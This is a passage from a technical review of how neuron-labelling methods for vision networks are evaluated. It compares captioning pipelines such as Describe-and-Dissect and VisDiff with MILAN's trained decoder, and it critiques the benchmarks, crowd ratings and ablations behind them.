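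The last row is another sign of the noise. The same pipeline scored 4.13 in layer 4 in one test and 3.78 in the other, although the two tests had the same setup, according to the earlier version by Bai and colleagues. This difference is almost three times the overall gain from ranking.

The choice of scoring formula made even less difference. The standard formula, which combines squared ranks with similarity to the exemplars, averaged 3.93. Squared ranks alone averaged 3.91, and the plain average of all ten ranks had the highest rating, 3.95. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust. The formulas may often select the same candidate, or they may select different candidates that raters like equally, and the averages don't show which. The test didn't include similarity to the exemplars alone, so it doesn't show whether the generated images' activations are needed.

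The raters in the formula test also excluded units they considered uninterpretable, which left 276 of a possible 400 ratings. Many polysemantic units were probably among those excluded, since their exemplars can look like a random collection. The choice of formula should matter most for these units, because the five candidates for each one may describe quite different things.

Judging by the ratings, most of a label's quality seems to be settled before the ranking step. This fits the design, since ranking cannot add a better candidate. GPT's first candidate already scored 3.84, and ranking added 0.13 points. That gain is about a quarter of the 0.48-point gap between Describe-and-Dissect and CLIP-Dissect in the paid study, though different people gave those ratings.

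But these ratings are a form of the exemplar test, which overly general labels can pass. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the label of a second-layer unit changed from "Visual Elements" to "colorful festive settings". The first label is nearly useless, yet a rater who takes the question literally should give it the highest rating. The ranking step is meant to reject such labels, so the ratings can miss much of the improvement it makes.

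Another weakness is that the raters judged the labels on the unit's top images, which are largely the same images that BLIP had captioned. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a label on images that weren't used to write it. Otherwise, a label gets credit for describing a coincidence among the exemplars, such as "fruit market stalls" for an orange unit.

Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest a way to catch labels that are too broad without favouring those that are too narrow. A single score would combine recall, measured by human raters on the top images, with precision, measured on generated images. To test the ranking step fairly with this score, the new images would have to come from a different text-to-image model or a collection of photographs, because the full pipeline already uses Stable Diffusion's images to help choose its label.

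## Comparing images through captions or directly

A method that works from captions misses whatever the captioner leaves out. But a language model can easily compare twenty short texts, while many image models of the early 2020s handled only one picture at a time. Measuring whether the lost detail matters more than the easier comparison requires groups of images whose shared property is already known, which it isn't for most hidden units.

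*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of this kind and a pipeline called VisDiff, which takes two sets of images, A and B, and returns a description that is true of A more often than of B. A unit's exemplars could serve as A and ordinary images from the probe dataset as B, but Dunlap and colleagues did not try this. Describe-and-Dissect gives its summarizer no set B, so the summarizer may propose "outdoor scenes" for exemplars that show the outdoors no more often than the rest of the probe dataset.

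VisDiff's study of image memorability was the closest it came to labelling a unit. Each photograph in the LaMem dataset has a score for how well people remember it, much as each image has an activation for a given unit. VisDiff compared the highest-scoring quarter of the photographs with the lowest, and produced descriptions such as "presence of humans" for the memorable images and "landscapes" for the forgettable ones. Dunlap and colleagues then used CLIP to match each test image to the closest of fifty such descriptions, half from each group. This predicted whether the image was memorable with 89.8 per cent accuracy.

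### A benchmark with known answers

VisDiffBench, the benchmark for VisDiff, has 187 pairs of image sets. For 150 of them, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that differ in one respect, and Dunlap and colleagues collected the top hundred Bing images for each sentence. One easy pair contrasts dogs playing in a park with cats playing in a park. A medium pair contrasts SUVs with sedans, and a hard pair contrasts people practising yoga in the mountains with people meditating there. The other 37 pairs come from two variants of ImageNet and differ mainly in style, such as sketches versus photographs.

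GPT-4 also marks the answers, giving a description 1 if it matches the correct one, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. On 200 descriptions, its marks correlated at 0.80 with the average marks of four people. The benchmark is hard for people too. Annotators who looked at the images agreed with 96 per cent of the official answers, but had written the same difference themselves only 76 per cent of the time.

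VisDiff draws twenty random images from each set and asks for ten candidate descriptions, then repeats this twice with new samples. Dunlap and colleagues compared three ways of producing the candidates:

- A captioner describes each image separately, and a language model compares the two lists of captions.
- A model that accepts images receives all forty as one picture, a grid with set A in the top half and set B in the bottom half.
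- BLIP-2 turns each image into an embedding (a list of numbers). The program subtracts the average embedding of B from that of A, and BLIP-2 turns the result into words.

The table gives the score of the top candidate after ranking with CLIP. The last column gives the best score among the top five.

| Source of the candidates | ImageNet variants | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
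| BLIP-2 captions, GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA-1.5 captions, GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| BLIP-2 captions, GPT-3.5 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Image grid, GPT-4V | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Image grid, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Subtracted embeddings, BLIP-2 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Captions beat LLaVA-1.5's grid and the embeddings by a large margin. Dunlap and colleagues write that this holds for the alternatives in general, but it does not hold for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V scored higher than captions on the easy pairs and the ImageNet variants, the same on the medium pairs, and 0.04 lower on the hard ones, the equivalent of two pairs out of fifty. Averaged over all 187 pairs, GPT-4V scored 0.78 and captions 0.75 for the top candidate, and 0.88 and 0.90 for the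 top five. Dunlap and colleagues chose captions for VisDiff because they scored highest on the hard pairs and cost less.

The two LLaVA-1.5 rows are a closer comparison, since the same model looks at the images in both. On the hard pairs, it scored 0.28 when it compared forty images in a grid and 0.51 when it captioned them one at a time and GPT-4 compared the captions. Some of the gain may come from captioning each image at full size. But GPT-4V scored 0.57 with the same kind of grid, so shrinking the images cannot explain most of LLaVA-1.5's low score. Captions probably helped mainly because they let a stronger model do the comparison.

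Subtracting embeddings works when one set has a property that the other lacks. Clip art minus ordinary images leaves something like "clip art", but a cat minus a dog does not correspond to any description. Exemplars that share one property, compared with a varied background set, might suit this method better than most of VisDiffBench does, though these experiments did not test that.

More detailed captions did not help much. LLaVA-1.5's captions averaged 391 characters and BLIP-2's 41, but the shorter captions did better on the hard pairs. Giving GPT-4 more captions helped only up to twenty per set; beyond that, results got worse. Dunlap and colleagues still chose the long captions, for their detail, when comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion. Using VisDiff, they found that the newer version drew more frames and borders. A program that searched for long white lines confirmed this, detecting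 them in 13.6 per cent of the newer version's images and 5.4 per cent of the older one's. So captions can convey visual features other than objects, at least when they are long enough to mention them.

### Ranking against the images

VisDiff's ranking step returns to the images. For each candidate y, it calculates the CLIP similarity v between the text and every image in both sets. The candidate's score is the probability that a random image a from A is closer to the text than a random image b from B,

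score(y) = P(v(a, y) > v(b, y)).

Suppose three images from A have similarities to the description of 0.31, 0.28 and 0.22, and three from B have 0.25, 0.20 and 0.18. The image from A is more similar to the description in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the score is 0.89. A useless description scores about 0.5. Unlike Describe-and-Dissect, VisDiff doesn't need generated images to compute its score, because it already has a second set for comparison.

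Without the ranking step, the top candidate's score on the hard pairs fell from 0.61 to 0.54, and the top-five score from 0.80 to 0.68.

Dunlap and colleagues also tried ranking candidates with yes-or-no questions. Either LLaVA-1.5 looked at each image and answered whether the candidate applied, or the language model Vicuna-1.5 answered from the image's BLIP-2 caption. On the hard pairs, the scores were 0.38 with the images and 0.31 with the captions, both well below CLIP's 0.61. Dunlap and colleagues attribute CLIP's lead mostly to its continuous scores, which distinguish a close match from a weak one.

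The gap was much larger on the ImageNet variants, at 0.78 with images and 0.42 with captions. Different models answered the questions, which may explain some of the gap, but a short caption may well read "a dog on a sofa" and omit that the picture is a sketch. Captions are therefore a poor way to check a label about style, even though the same BLIP-2 captions produced good candidates for these pairs. A candidate can appear if only some captions mention the style, whereas checking a label image by image depends on every caption.

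### Differences that captions miss

In one hard pair of image sets, one set shows cupcakes with buttercream and the other shows cupcakes with fondant. BLIP-2's captions were too generic to mention the icing, so VisDiff missed the difference. For a pair of bonsai sets, GPT-4 proposed "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption", which describes the text instead of the trees. A summarizer that works directly from the images could not make this second mistake.

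Other failures come from CLIP. It handles position badly, so the ranking step tends to place descriptions such as "a plant to the left of the couch" too low. It also ranked "Images of seagulls in flight" above "birds in flight" for a set of flying birds, because a few unusually high similarities can raise the rank of a description that is too specific.

VisDiffBench has few tests of such problems. Dunlap and colleagues note that it leaves out differences in the position and size of objects and in image quality. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well captions work for abstract units, whose exemplars may share only a layout.

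*ImageSet2Text* (2025) still compares images through text, but it replaces the separate captions with a graph that describes each set as a whole. It produced better descriptions in five of six cases that Dunlap and colleagues had published as failures. A new method had little room to do worse on these cases, since the earlier results had failed on all six.

### A repetition with newer models

In VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues gave GPT-4V forty images as one grid because that was how they could show them together. Newer models accept many separate images. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison using one such model, Qwen3-VL-30B, for all three ways of producing candidates, so comparing images and comparing captions differed only in whether the model captioned the images first.

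Their benchmark has 320 pairs of image sets showing road users and other objects found on roads. The images in 180 pairs come from web searches. The other 140 pairs contain crops from driving datasets, sorted either by human annotations or by CLIP. A larger version of CLIP's successor, SigLIP 2, ranked the candidates in every row but the last. In that row, Qwen3-VL received up to a hundred images per set and proposed and ranked the candidates in a single step.

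| Source of the candidates | Web images | Sorted by annotations | Sorted by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images directly | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Captions | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Subtracted embeddings | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Images directly, no separate ranking | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Images and captions did about equally well. Truetsch and colleagues contrast this with VisDiff, where captions had an advantage, and credit the newer models for the change. But VisDiff's captions had hardly any advantage over GPT-4V, so in both experiments a capable model did about as well from captions as from images. In both, the separate ranking step also made a larger difference than the choice between captions and images.

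The result applies to differences that people can name, such as a parked car versus a stopped car with a driver inside. It is also an average, so the two methods may have succeeded on different pairs. Combining their candidates before ranking would show whether each method finds differences the other misses.

Truetsch and colleagues also diluted the sets by adding unrelated images to both. Accuracy held steady until the added images made up about half of each set, then fell quickly. No method was reliable when very few images showed the difference. Accuracy fell fastest without the separate ranking step, which can find a weak pattern across thousands of images even when the model has seen only a small sample.

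### Adding images to captions of X-rays

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, adapted VisDiff to chest X-rays, where the important differences are often subtle. They built 57 pairs of image sets with differences that radiologists had checked. They report a score for the top candidate and a looser score that counts a correct description anywhere on the list of candidates.

| Version | Top candidate | Anywhere on the list |
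|---|---|---|
| VisDiff with general models | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Medical captioner | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Medical ranking model added | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Medical instructions added | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| X-ray images added to the captions | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The medical captioner put many more correct descriptions on the list, but few ranked first until Shen and colleagues also replaced CLIP with a medical model. This separates the effects of the two stages more clearly than the Describe-and-Dissect ablations do. When the captioner lacked the right vocabulary, most of the correct descriptions never reached the ranking step.

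In the last row, the summarizer, GPT-4.1-nano, received grids of X-rays as well as the captions. Shen and colleagues take the gain to confirm that images and captions carry different information. That is plausible, but the gain in the top score is two pairs out of 57. On the thirteen hardest pairs, the score fell from 0.08 to 0, a loss of one pair. Feeding the best five candidates back to the summarizer for further rounds helped more, raising the overall score from 0.33 to 0.44.

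The looser score reached 0.97 when radiologists' reports replaced the generated captions. This shows that text can work well when it mentions the relevant feature, but the test favours the reports because Shen and colleagues had used them to sort the X-rays into sets.

### Replacing the captioner and summarizer with one model

There is much less evidence on actual units. Bai and colleagues replaced both BLIP and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text. Many of the example labels were similar, and some from the original two-model version were better. They attribute the better labels to better captions from BLIP and argue that using two models lets a user choose a specialist for each task.

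It is unclear whether this test removed the captions, because Bai and colleagues describe the change as using GPT-4o's "image caption capabilities". If GPT-4o described each exemplar and then summarized its own descriptions, the test compared one captioner and summarizer with another. The test shows whether going through text matters only if GPT-4o looked at the exemplars together. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a pipeline that starts by turning images into text probably misses purely visual elements in lower layers, so a direct comparison would be most useful for those layers.

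The more recent *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses text for a practical reason. It builds an image classifier from a small selection of units from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another network's activations into thousands of separate features. An agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B then labels the selected units by running experiments on them.

The agent's first message contains the activations of a unit's four strongest exemplars and a written summary of what the exemplars show. The summary replaces the images, which would not fit in the model's context window, the amount of input it can handle at once. The same Qwen3-VL-8B model that runs the agent writes the summary. The agent can still generate or edit images, measure how strongly they activate the unit and look at the results. But its instructions allow it to answer immediately if the exemplar evidence seems decisive,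 and a label given then depends entirely on the summary.

Stammer and colleagues do not compare labels made using the summary with labels made using the images, and they leave checking the labels' accuracy to future work. They do show one label that is too specific, "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", for a unit whose exemplars include what look like chainsaw handles. They suspect the mistake happened because the two objects look similar. An early mention of a nozzle in the summary could also have led the agent to this label, but we can't tell without a run that starts from the images.

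## Describe-and-Dissect against MILAN, a trained decoder

MILAN is the main alternative to captioning for writing free-text labels. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues trained it on descriptions that people wrote for the exemplars of about 20,000 units (*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, 2022). Describe-and-Dissect scored higher in almost every comparison that Bai and colleagues ran, but several of these comparisons put MILAN at a disadvantage. The two methods also differ in much more than their use of captions.

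### How MILAN labels a unit

Hernandez and colleagues took units from seven networks. Six were versions of the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-152 and the image generator BigGAN, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places365. The seventh was DINO, a vision transformer trained without category labels. For each unit, they found the fifteen images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where its activation was high. Three crowd workers per unit then summarized in one sentence what the highlighted regions showed. The workers earned 8 cents per description, or just under $5,000 for roughly 60,000 descriptions. Existing caption datasets were unsuitable because their captions describe the scene in one image, not what regions of several images have in common.

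MILAN runs each exemplar through ResNet-101, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and collects its activations at five depths. The earliest of these layers respond to features such as edges and colours, and the latest to objects. At each depth, MILAN sums the activations inside the highlighted region, so each exemplar becomes one long list of numbers. The decoder, a small recurrent network, takes all fifteen lists and generates a description one word at a time, reweighting the exemplars for each word.

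People's descriptions are often accurate but too general. Hernandez and colleagues mention a unit in AlexNet that responds to text on screens, which a person described simply as "text". A decoder that imitates people would do the same, so MILAN scores each possible description d of the exemplars E with

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

The first term comes from the decoder's estimate of how likely a person is to describe these exemplars with d. The second comes from another small model, trained only on the text of the descriptions, which estimates how likely a person is to use d for any unit. Subtracting the second term favours descriptions that suit this unit and few others, and the weight λ sets the strength of this preference.

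With invented probabilities, natural logarithms and λ = 0.2, the unit for text on screens might get these scores:

| Description | Probability for these exemplars | Probability for any unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| text | 0.10 | 0.02 | −1.52 |
| text on screens | 0.06 | 0.0001 | −0.97 |

The decoder alone would produce "text", but "text on screens" gets the higher score. "Text on screens" is 200 times rarer in general, so it scores higher as long as its probability for these exemplars is at least 35 per cent of that of "text".

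Setting λ to 1 rewards specific descriptions more, but it also penalises common words such as "the" and tends to produce ungrammatical sentences. Hernandez and colleagues therefore set λ to 0.2 and apply the score only to fifty highly probable descriptions found by searching the decoder's output. Describe-and-Dissect similarly chooses among five candidates, but it tests them on new images, which MILAN never does.

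### The case for skipping captions

MILAN's decoder works from the exemplars' visual features rather than from captions, so it can use a shared pattern that no caption mentions. Suppose a unit responds to stripes, and its exemplars include a zebra, a striped deckchair and a man in a striped shirt. If Describe-and-Dissect captions these as "a zebra in a field", "a chair on a beach" and "a man at a bus stop", its summarizer cannot find the stripes. In MILAN, the same stripe-sensitive ResNet-101 channels would be active for every exemplar, and the decoder can learn to write "stripes" whenever those channels are active.

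The highlighting also helps by showing the decoder which part of an object matters. MILAN produced the label "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" for a unit in a network it had not been trained on. A captioner is very unlikely to write anything like that for a single photograph. Hernandez and colleagues also cite an earlier project that used an existing captioner to describe clusters of images. They note that its descriptions missed low-level visual features the images shared.

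*DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) provides further evidence that early layers hold information a decoder can put into words. Its decoder, trained on three million ordinary captioned images, describes what a chosen layer encodes about one image. For a photograph of a zebra, it associated the latest of three layers most with the word "zebra", the middle one with "animal" and the earliest with "pattern". By contrast, a captioner gives the photograph the same caption whichever layer the unit is in.

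MILAN still loses some visual information when it adds up the activations in a region, because the sums discard their positions. For a high-low frequency detector, the sums would include fine detail and smoothness but not which side each was on. The decoder could recover the arrangement only if ResNet-101 had channels that respond to it. The decoder can also only use words it learned from the annotators.

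### MILAN's own tests

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether MILAN works on networks it has not seen by training it on six of the seven networks and comparing its labels for the seventh with people's descriptions. Separately, they trained it on 90 per cent of one network's units and tested it on the rest. The table gives BERTScores for the four classifiers, and its last column shows how well the annotators agreed with each other.

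| Network | MILAN, trained on six other networks | MILAN, trained on the same network | Decoder alone, six other networks | Network Dissection | Between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

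These scores are not comparable with the BERTScores of about 0.8 in Bai and colleagues' experiments. They are much lower, presumably because Hernandez and colleagues rescaled them so that unrelated texts score about 0.

For three of the four classifiers, training on other networks worked about as well as training on the same one, which is a good sign for a method meant to label new networks. Rewarding specific descriptions improved the score in every case, although by only 0.01 for the last network. MILAN did worse when the training networks differed more from the labelled ones, scoring 0.28 when trained on AlexNet and used to label ResNet-152, and 0.27 when trained on BigGAN and used to label classifiers. Its labels for unfamiliar things were sometimes wrong or vague. It labelled a unit whose exemplars included musical instruments "noodle dishes", and a unit for sea life "similar color patterns".

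In the last column, MILAN's labels agree with the annotators better than the annotators agree with each other, which is a reason for caution. MILAN might have learned to average out people's quirks, or to write short, general phrases that resemble almost any description. Hernandez and colleagues treat these tests as a sanity check and argue for judging labels by how well they work in use.

One of their practical tests supports MILAN more directly. They trained a network on photographs of ten categories, with the category's name printed in a corner of half the photographs. The network learned to rely on the text, and its accuracy was only 58.8 per cent on new photographs with randomly chosen names printed on them. They used MILAN's labels to find 300 units that seemed to respond to text, and switching off 13 of them raised the accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Switching off units in a similar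 order without using the labels gained less than 1 point. They chose the number 13 using the misleading photographs, but choosing the number without them still gained 3.1 points. "Text" is a broad category, though, so general labels were good enough for this task.

### Naming the final layer's categories

Bai and colleagues compared Describe-and-Dissect with MILAN in three main ways:

| Comparison | Measure | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
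|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer of ResNet-50 | CLIP similarity to the category name | 0.7080 | 0.7598 |
| | mpnet similarity | 0.2788 | 0.4588 |
| | BERTScore | 0.8206 | 0.8286 |
| Crowd ratings, ResNet-50 | Average out of 5 | 3.21 | 4.15 |
| | Chosen as best of four labels | 13.29% | 50.89% |
| Crowd ratings, ResNet-18 | Average out of 5 | 3.14 | 4.14 |
| | Chosen as best of four labels | 13.32% | 54.67% |
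| Finding a unit for a new class | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | 0.591 | 0.704 |
| | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 0.651 | 0.740 |
| | AUROC, Places365 | 0.650 | 0.709 |

In the final-layer comparison, the lead looks small with CLIP and BERTScore, which give high scores even to unrelated short texts, and large with mpnet, which scores such texts much lower.

But the final layer suits a captioner unusually well, because most ImageNet categories are objects and captioners are best at naming the main object. MILAN's advantage with patterns helps little here. CLIP-Dissect, which picks its labels from a list of single words, does better still, scoring 0.7900 with CLIP and 0.5257 with mpnet when Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the same layer.

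The comparison also tests MILAN on final-layer units, which it was not trained on, since Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions only for hidden units. A final-layer unit returns one number per image, so there is no activation map from which to highlight a region, and MILAN presumably had to work from whole images.

General labels score much lower than exact category names in this test, even when they are correct. Oikarinen and Weng count 118 units for dog breeds in this layer and 59 for birds. "Dogs" is correct for all 118, but it is less similar to "Pembroke" than the breed name would be. MILAN's low mpnet score shows that its labels are far from the category names, but it doesn't distinguish wrong labels from those that are merely broad.

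MILAN's two similarity scores are identical to those Oikarinen and Weng published earlier, so Bai and colleagues probably reused them. In that case, MILAN's exemplars came only from the ImageNet validation images, while Describe-and-Dissect could also use images from Broden. This probably made little difference, since adding Broden left CLIP-Dissect's scores almost unchanged.

### What the crowd ratings can support

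The crowd study covered 800 units of ResNet-50 and 200 of ResNet-18, each rated by three people. With a sample this large, chance cannot explain the 0.94-point gap between Describe-and-Dissect and MILAN on ResNet-50. The doubts are about which answers the study counted and what the raters saw.

Bai and colleagues discarded a response if the label chosen as best was not among those the same person had rated highest. This left 1,744 of 2,400 responses for ResNet-50 and 443 of 600 for ResNet-18. The rule is reasonable, since someone who clicks at random will often break it, and it applies equally to every method. It is also unlikely to have produced Describe-and-Dissect's lead. Describe-and-Dissect's label was the favourite in about 888 of the valid ResNet-50 responses and MILAN's in about 232, so the two would have tied only if all 656 discarded responses had favoured MILAN. If people had on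 average rated the two labels equally in those responses, including them would shrink the rating gap to about 0.68 points.

The choice of images is a more serious problem. Raters saw the ten images, including crops, with the highest mean activation, and Describe-and-Dissect picks its exemplars the same way. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by maximum would probably have been better for MILAN. CLIP-Dissect, which also uses the mean, came second, although that doesn't prove the choice of images helped it.

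The raters also saw the images without highlighting, although MILAN's labels describe highlighted regions. Someone who sees ten ordinary photographs can easily check "red-themed scenes" but not "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". Bai and colleagues reply that the crops provide similar information. A crop shows where the activation was high, but a rectangle around a table includes the whole table, whereas highlighting can mark only its upper edge.

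The evaluation question, whether a label "accurately describes most of the above 10 images", also matched Describe-and-Dissect's instructions more closely than MILAN's. Describe-and-Dissect instructed GPT-3.5 to find a label that represents most of the similarities among the captions, while MILAN instructed its annotators to summarize everything in the highlighted regions.

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that overly general labels can pass this kind of test. If MILAN's labels were general but true, raters who took them literally should have scored them highly. The average score was 3.21, close to "neither agree nor disagree", which suggests that many labels were wrong for the images shown or that raters penalised vagueness. Oikarinen and Weng inspected examples of MILAN's labels and found both wrong labels and vague ones.

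Oikarinen and colleagues also used an automated version of the prediction test to compare the methods before choosing which to include in their crowd study. They used SigLIP to estimate how well each label applied to 10,000 images, then correlated the estimates with the units' activations.

| Method | ResNet-50, last block | Vision transformer, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |
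| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.241 | 0.297 |

Describe-and-Dissect still scores higher than MILAN when the evaluation uses no selected exemplars or raters. The ResNet-50 result is the better evidence, because MILAN needs an activation map and the transformer's units have only one value per image. Oikarinen and colleagues filled a map with copies of that value and warn that this may have hurt some methods. On ResNet-50 they used the mean of each map, which is fair in the last block because the network averages these maps before classifying. But Describe-and-Dissect and MILAN both did worse than CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, which choose labels from a fixed list, so a high rating on ten images is weak evidence of how well a label fits the rest of a unit's behaviour.

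### Using labels to find a unit for a new class

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the labels help find a unit that detects a given class. They labelled every unit in the last block of ResNet-50 with each method, took the name of a class from another dataset, and found the unit whose label was closest to it in meaning. They used that unit's mean activation as a detector for the class and scored it by AUROC, the probability that a random image of the class activates the unit more than a random image of something else. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

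Describe-and-Dissect's labels led to better detectors than MILAN's on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, its score was 0.20 above chance and MILAN's was 0.09 above. This comparison avoids the main problems with the ratings, since it involves no raters and uses images that neither method used to write its labels. It also penalises vague labels, because if many units are labelled "animals", the label is little help in finding the one that responds to frogs.

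Bai and colleagues note some overlap between the classes and ImageNet, so not all of the classes are new to the network. Many CIFAR classes are broader versions of ImageNet categories, and a network that can recognise 118 breeds of dog probably has hidden units that respond to dogs in general. This does not favour either method, because both label the same units.

The test's tie-breaking rule may affect the size of the gap. When several units share the closest label, the test averages their scores. If MILAN's labels are as general as Bai and colleagues believe, they repeat more often, so MILAN's score would more often be the average of a group that includes weak detectors. A more distinctive label from Describe-and-Dissect might pick out a single good unit. The penalty is partly fair, but using a small search to choose one of the tied units would show how much of the gap comes from averaging.

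The test also covers only labels close to a class name. A correct label such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" would probably never be selected, so it would not count in MILAN's favor. A natural extension would be to find units for a set of textures or layouts.

### Why people's descriptions made a poor yardstick

Hidden units have no category names, so MILAN's annotations seem like the obvious reference for them. Bai and colleagues tried these annotations on 103 ResNet-152 units for which at least two of the three annotations were similar. They chose exemplars by maximum activation, as for the original annotations, and used a version of MILAN trained only on Places365 networks so that it had not seen these units. They compared each method's labels with the annotations, and included a meaningless control that labelled every unit "depictions".

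| Label | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.7698 | 0.1391 | 0.8472 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.7390 | 0.1970 | 0.8368 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.7766 | 0.1089 | 0.8489 |
| "depictions" for every unit | 0.7864 | 0.2496 | 0.8541 |
| Another person's annotation | 0.7884 | 0.1215 | 0.8482 |

"Depictions" scored higher on average than every labelling method on all three measures. Describe-and-Dissect beat it only in the last of the four layers, and only on CLIP and BERTScore. On two of the measures, "depictions" was closer to one person's annotation than a second person's was. Bai and colleagues conclude that the annotations are too noisy to serve as correct answers.

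The rejection removes the only comparison in which Describe-and-Dissect did not clearly beat MILAN. There, it led by less than 0.01 with CLIP and BERTScore and trailed by 0.03 with mpnet. The rejection is still sound, because a ranking that puts an uninformative word first is unreliable.

The text measures may be as much at fault as the annotations. Three people described one unit in ResNet-152 as "objects that are in pairs", "the edge of two round things next to each other" and "two of the same object next to each other". These descriptions agree well but share few words, so a measure of text similarity may not detect the agreement. For another unit, people wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". One listed the contents, one described the shape and one named a single kind of object. Each description might be partly right, but a text measure would score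 them as dissimilar. The annotations might still be useful if people or a capable language model judged whether a label and an annotation could describe the same unit.

The "depictions" result also weakens the evidence from MILAN's own tests, which used BERTScore against the same annotations. MILAN's labels resembled people's descriptions more than Network Dissection's did. But without the score of one label given to every unit, the tests can't show how much of that resemblance comes from describing each unit correctly.

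### Training, or older and smaller models?

Describe-and-Dissect gets better results than MILAN, but this may not be because it uses captions instead of decoding visual features. The methods also differ in whether they train on descriptions of units, how large their models are, and whether they test labels on generated images.

The generated images probably explain little of the gap in ratings. Without the ranking step, GPT's first candidate still averaged 3.84, well above MILAN's 3.21, although the two averages come from different raters.

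Model size is likely to matter more. BLIP and GPT-3.5 learned from huge collections of images and text, while MILAN's decoder learned all its language from the annotations. In the generalization tests, Hernandez and colleagues found that the decoder's labels averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words in total, while the annotators' averaged 4.5 words and used about 4,600. The decoder was less specific than the people it learned from, despite a score designed to make its labels more specific, so the annotations cannot be the only cause of MILAN's general labels.

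MILAN's training data seems to be one cause of its labelling errors. Oikarinen and Weng compared versions of MILAN trained on different networks. A version trained only on Places365 networks labelled spiders poorly in an ImageNet network, and a version trained only on ImageNet networks labelled a bus unit in a Places365 network "vehicles". These are selected examples, but since the versions had the same design and size, the training data is the likely explanation. Kopf and colleagues likewise name MILAN's need for a special dataset as its main limitation on tasks beyond that dataset.

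Dani and colleagues came closest to separating the two causes by training newer decoders, DeViL and the image captioner ClipCap, on MILAN's annotations. Both connect visual features to a pretrained language model. The average BERTScore over Hernandez and colleagues' thirteen generalization experiments was 0.362 for MILAN, 0.381 for ClipCap and 0.382 for DeViL.

This could mean that the annotations limit any decoder trained on them, or that BERTScore barely reflects the improvement. Dani and colleagues favour the second explanation because DeViL and ClipCap score almost the same on BERTScore, but DeViL scores clearly higher on other measures of text similarity, such as 33.7 against 25.1 on CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive words. They report no such scores for MILAN, and all these measures depend on the annotations. The language models were also small (the version of OPT had 125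 million parameters), so the experiment provides little evidence of what a much larger decoder could learn from the same descriptions.

Training a decoder makes labelling faster. On the same graphics processor, Oikarinen and colleagues needed about an hour to label the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last block with MILAN, and about 55 hours with Describe-and-Dissect. Once someone has paid for the annotations and trained the decoder, MILAN can label another network quickly.

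A cleaner experiment would give one modern model that accepts many images the same highlighted exemplars in three conditions: captioning them separately and summarizing the captions, looking at them together, and looking at them together after training on MILAN's annotations. Comparing the first two conditions would show how much information is lost by captioning the exemplars separately, and comparing the last two would show how much the training adds. All three sets of labels could then go through the same ranking step. Bai and colleagues suggest applying that step to MILAN's best few descriptions, which would take less work as a start because MILAN already produces fifty for each unit.

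## Units with several meanings and units that respond to abstract patterns

Average scores are taken over randomly chosen units, so they are little help in judging how a captioning pipeline handles units with several meanings or units that respond to abstract patterns, which should be the hardest to label. Bai and colleagues also describe four ResNet-50 units on which Describe-and-Dissect failed, and these are more informative.

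### Four units with poor labels

| Unit | What it seems to respond to | Fault in the label |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, unit 106 | Something less obvious than a single object | Names one element of the exemplars |
| Layer 3, unit 193 | Several unrelated things, or nothing clear | "Patterned items" |
| Layer 3, unit 515 | Animal ears | Leaves out the ears and adds "resting" |
| Layer 4, unit 1880 | Line patterns | Misses the lines, which are part of natural scenes and other things |

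The middle column is Bai and colleagues' own reading of the exemplars. They don't trace the failures to particular stages, so the explanations below are inferences from how the program works.

For unit 515, the captioner is the most likely cause of the label's error. A caption for a photo of a dog on a sofa rarely mentions the dog's ears. Cropping should help, but a rectangle around two ears usually contains most of a head, which BLIP would still call a dog. "Resting" probably entered the label because several captions described an animal lying down. The ranking step was unlikely to remove it, since pictures of resting animals show ears and so activate the unit.

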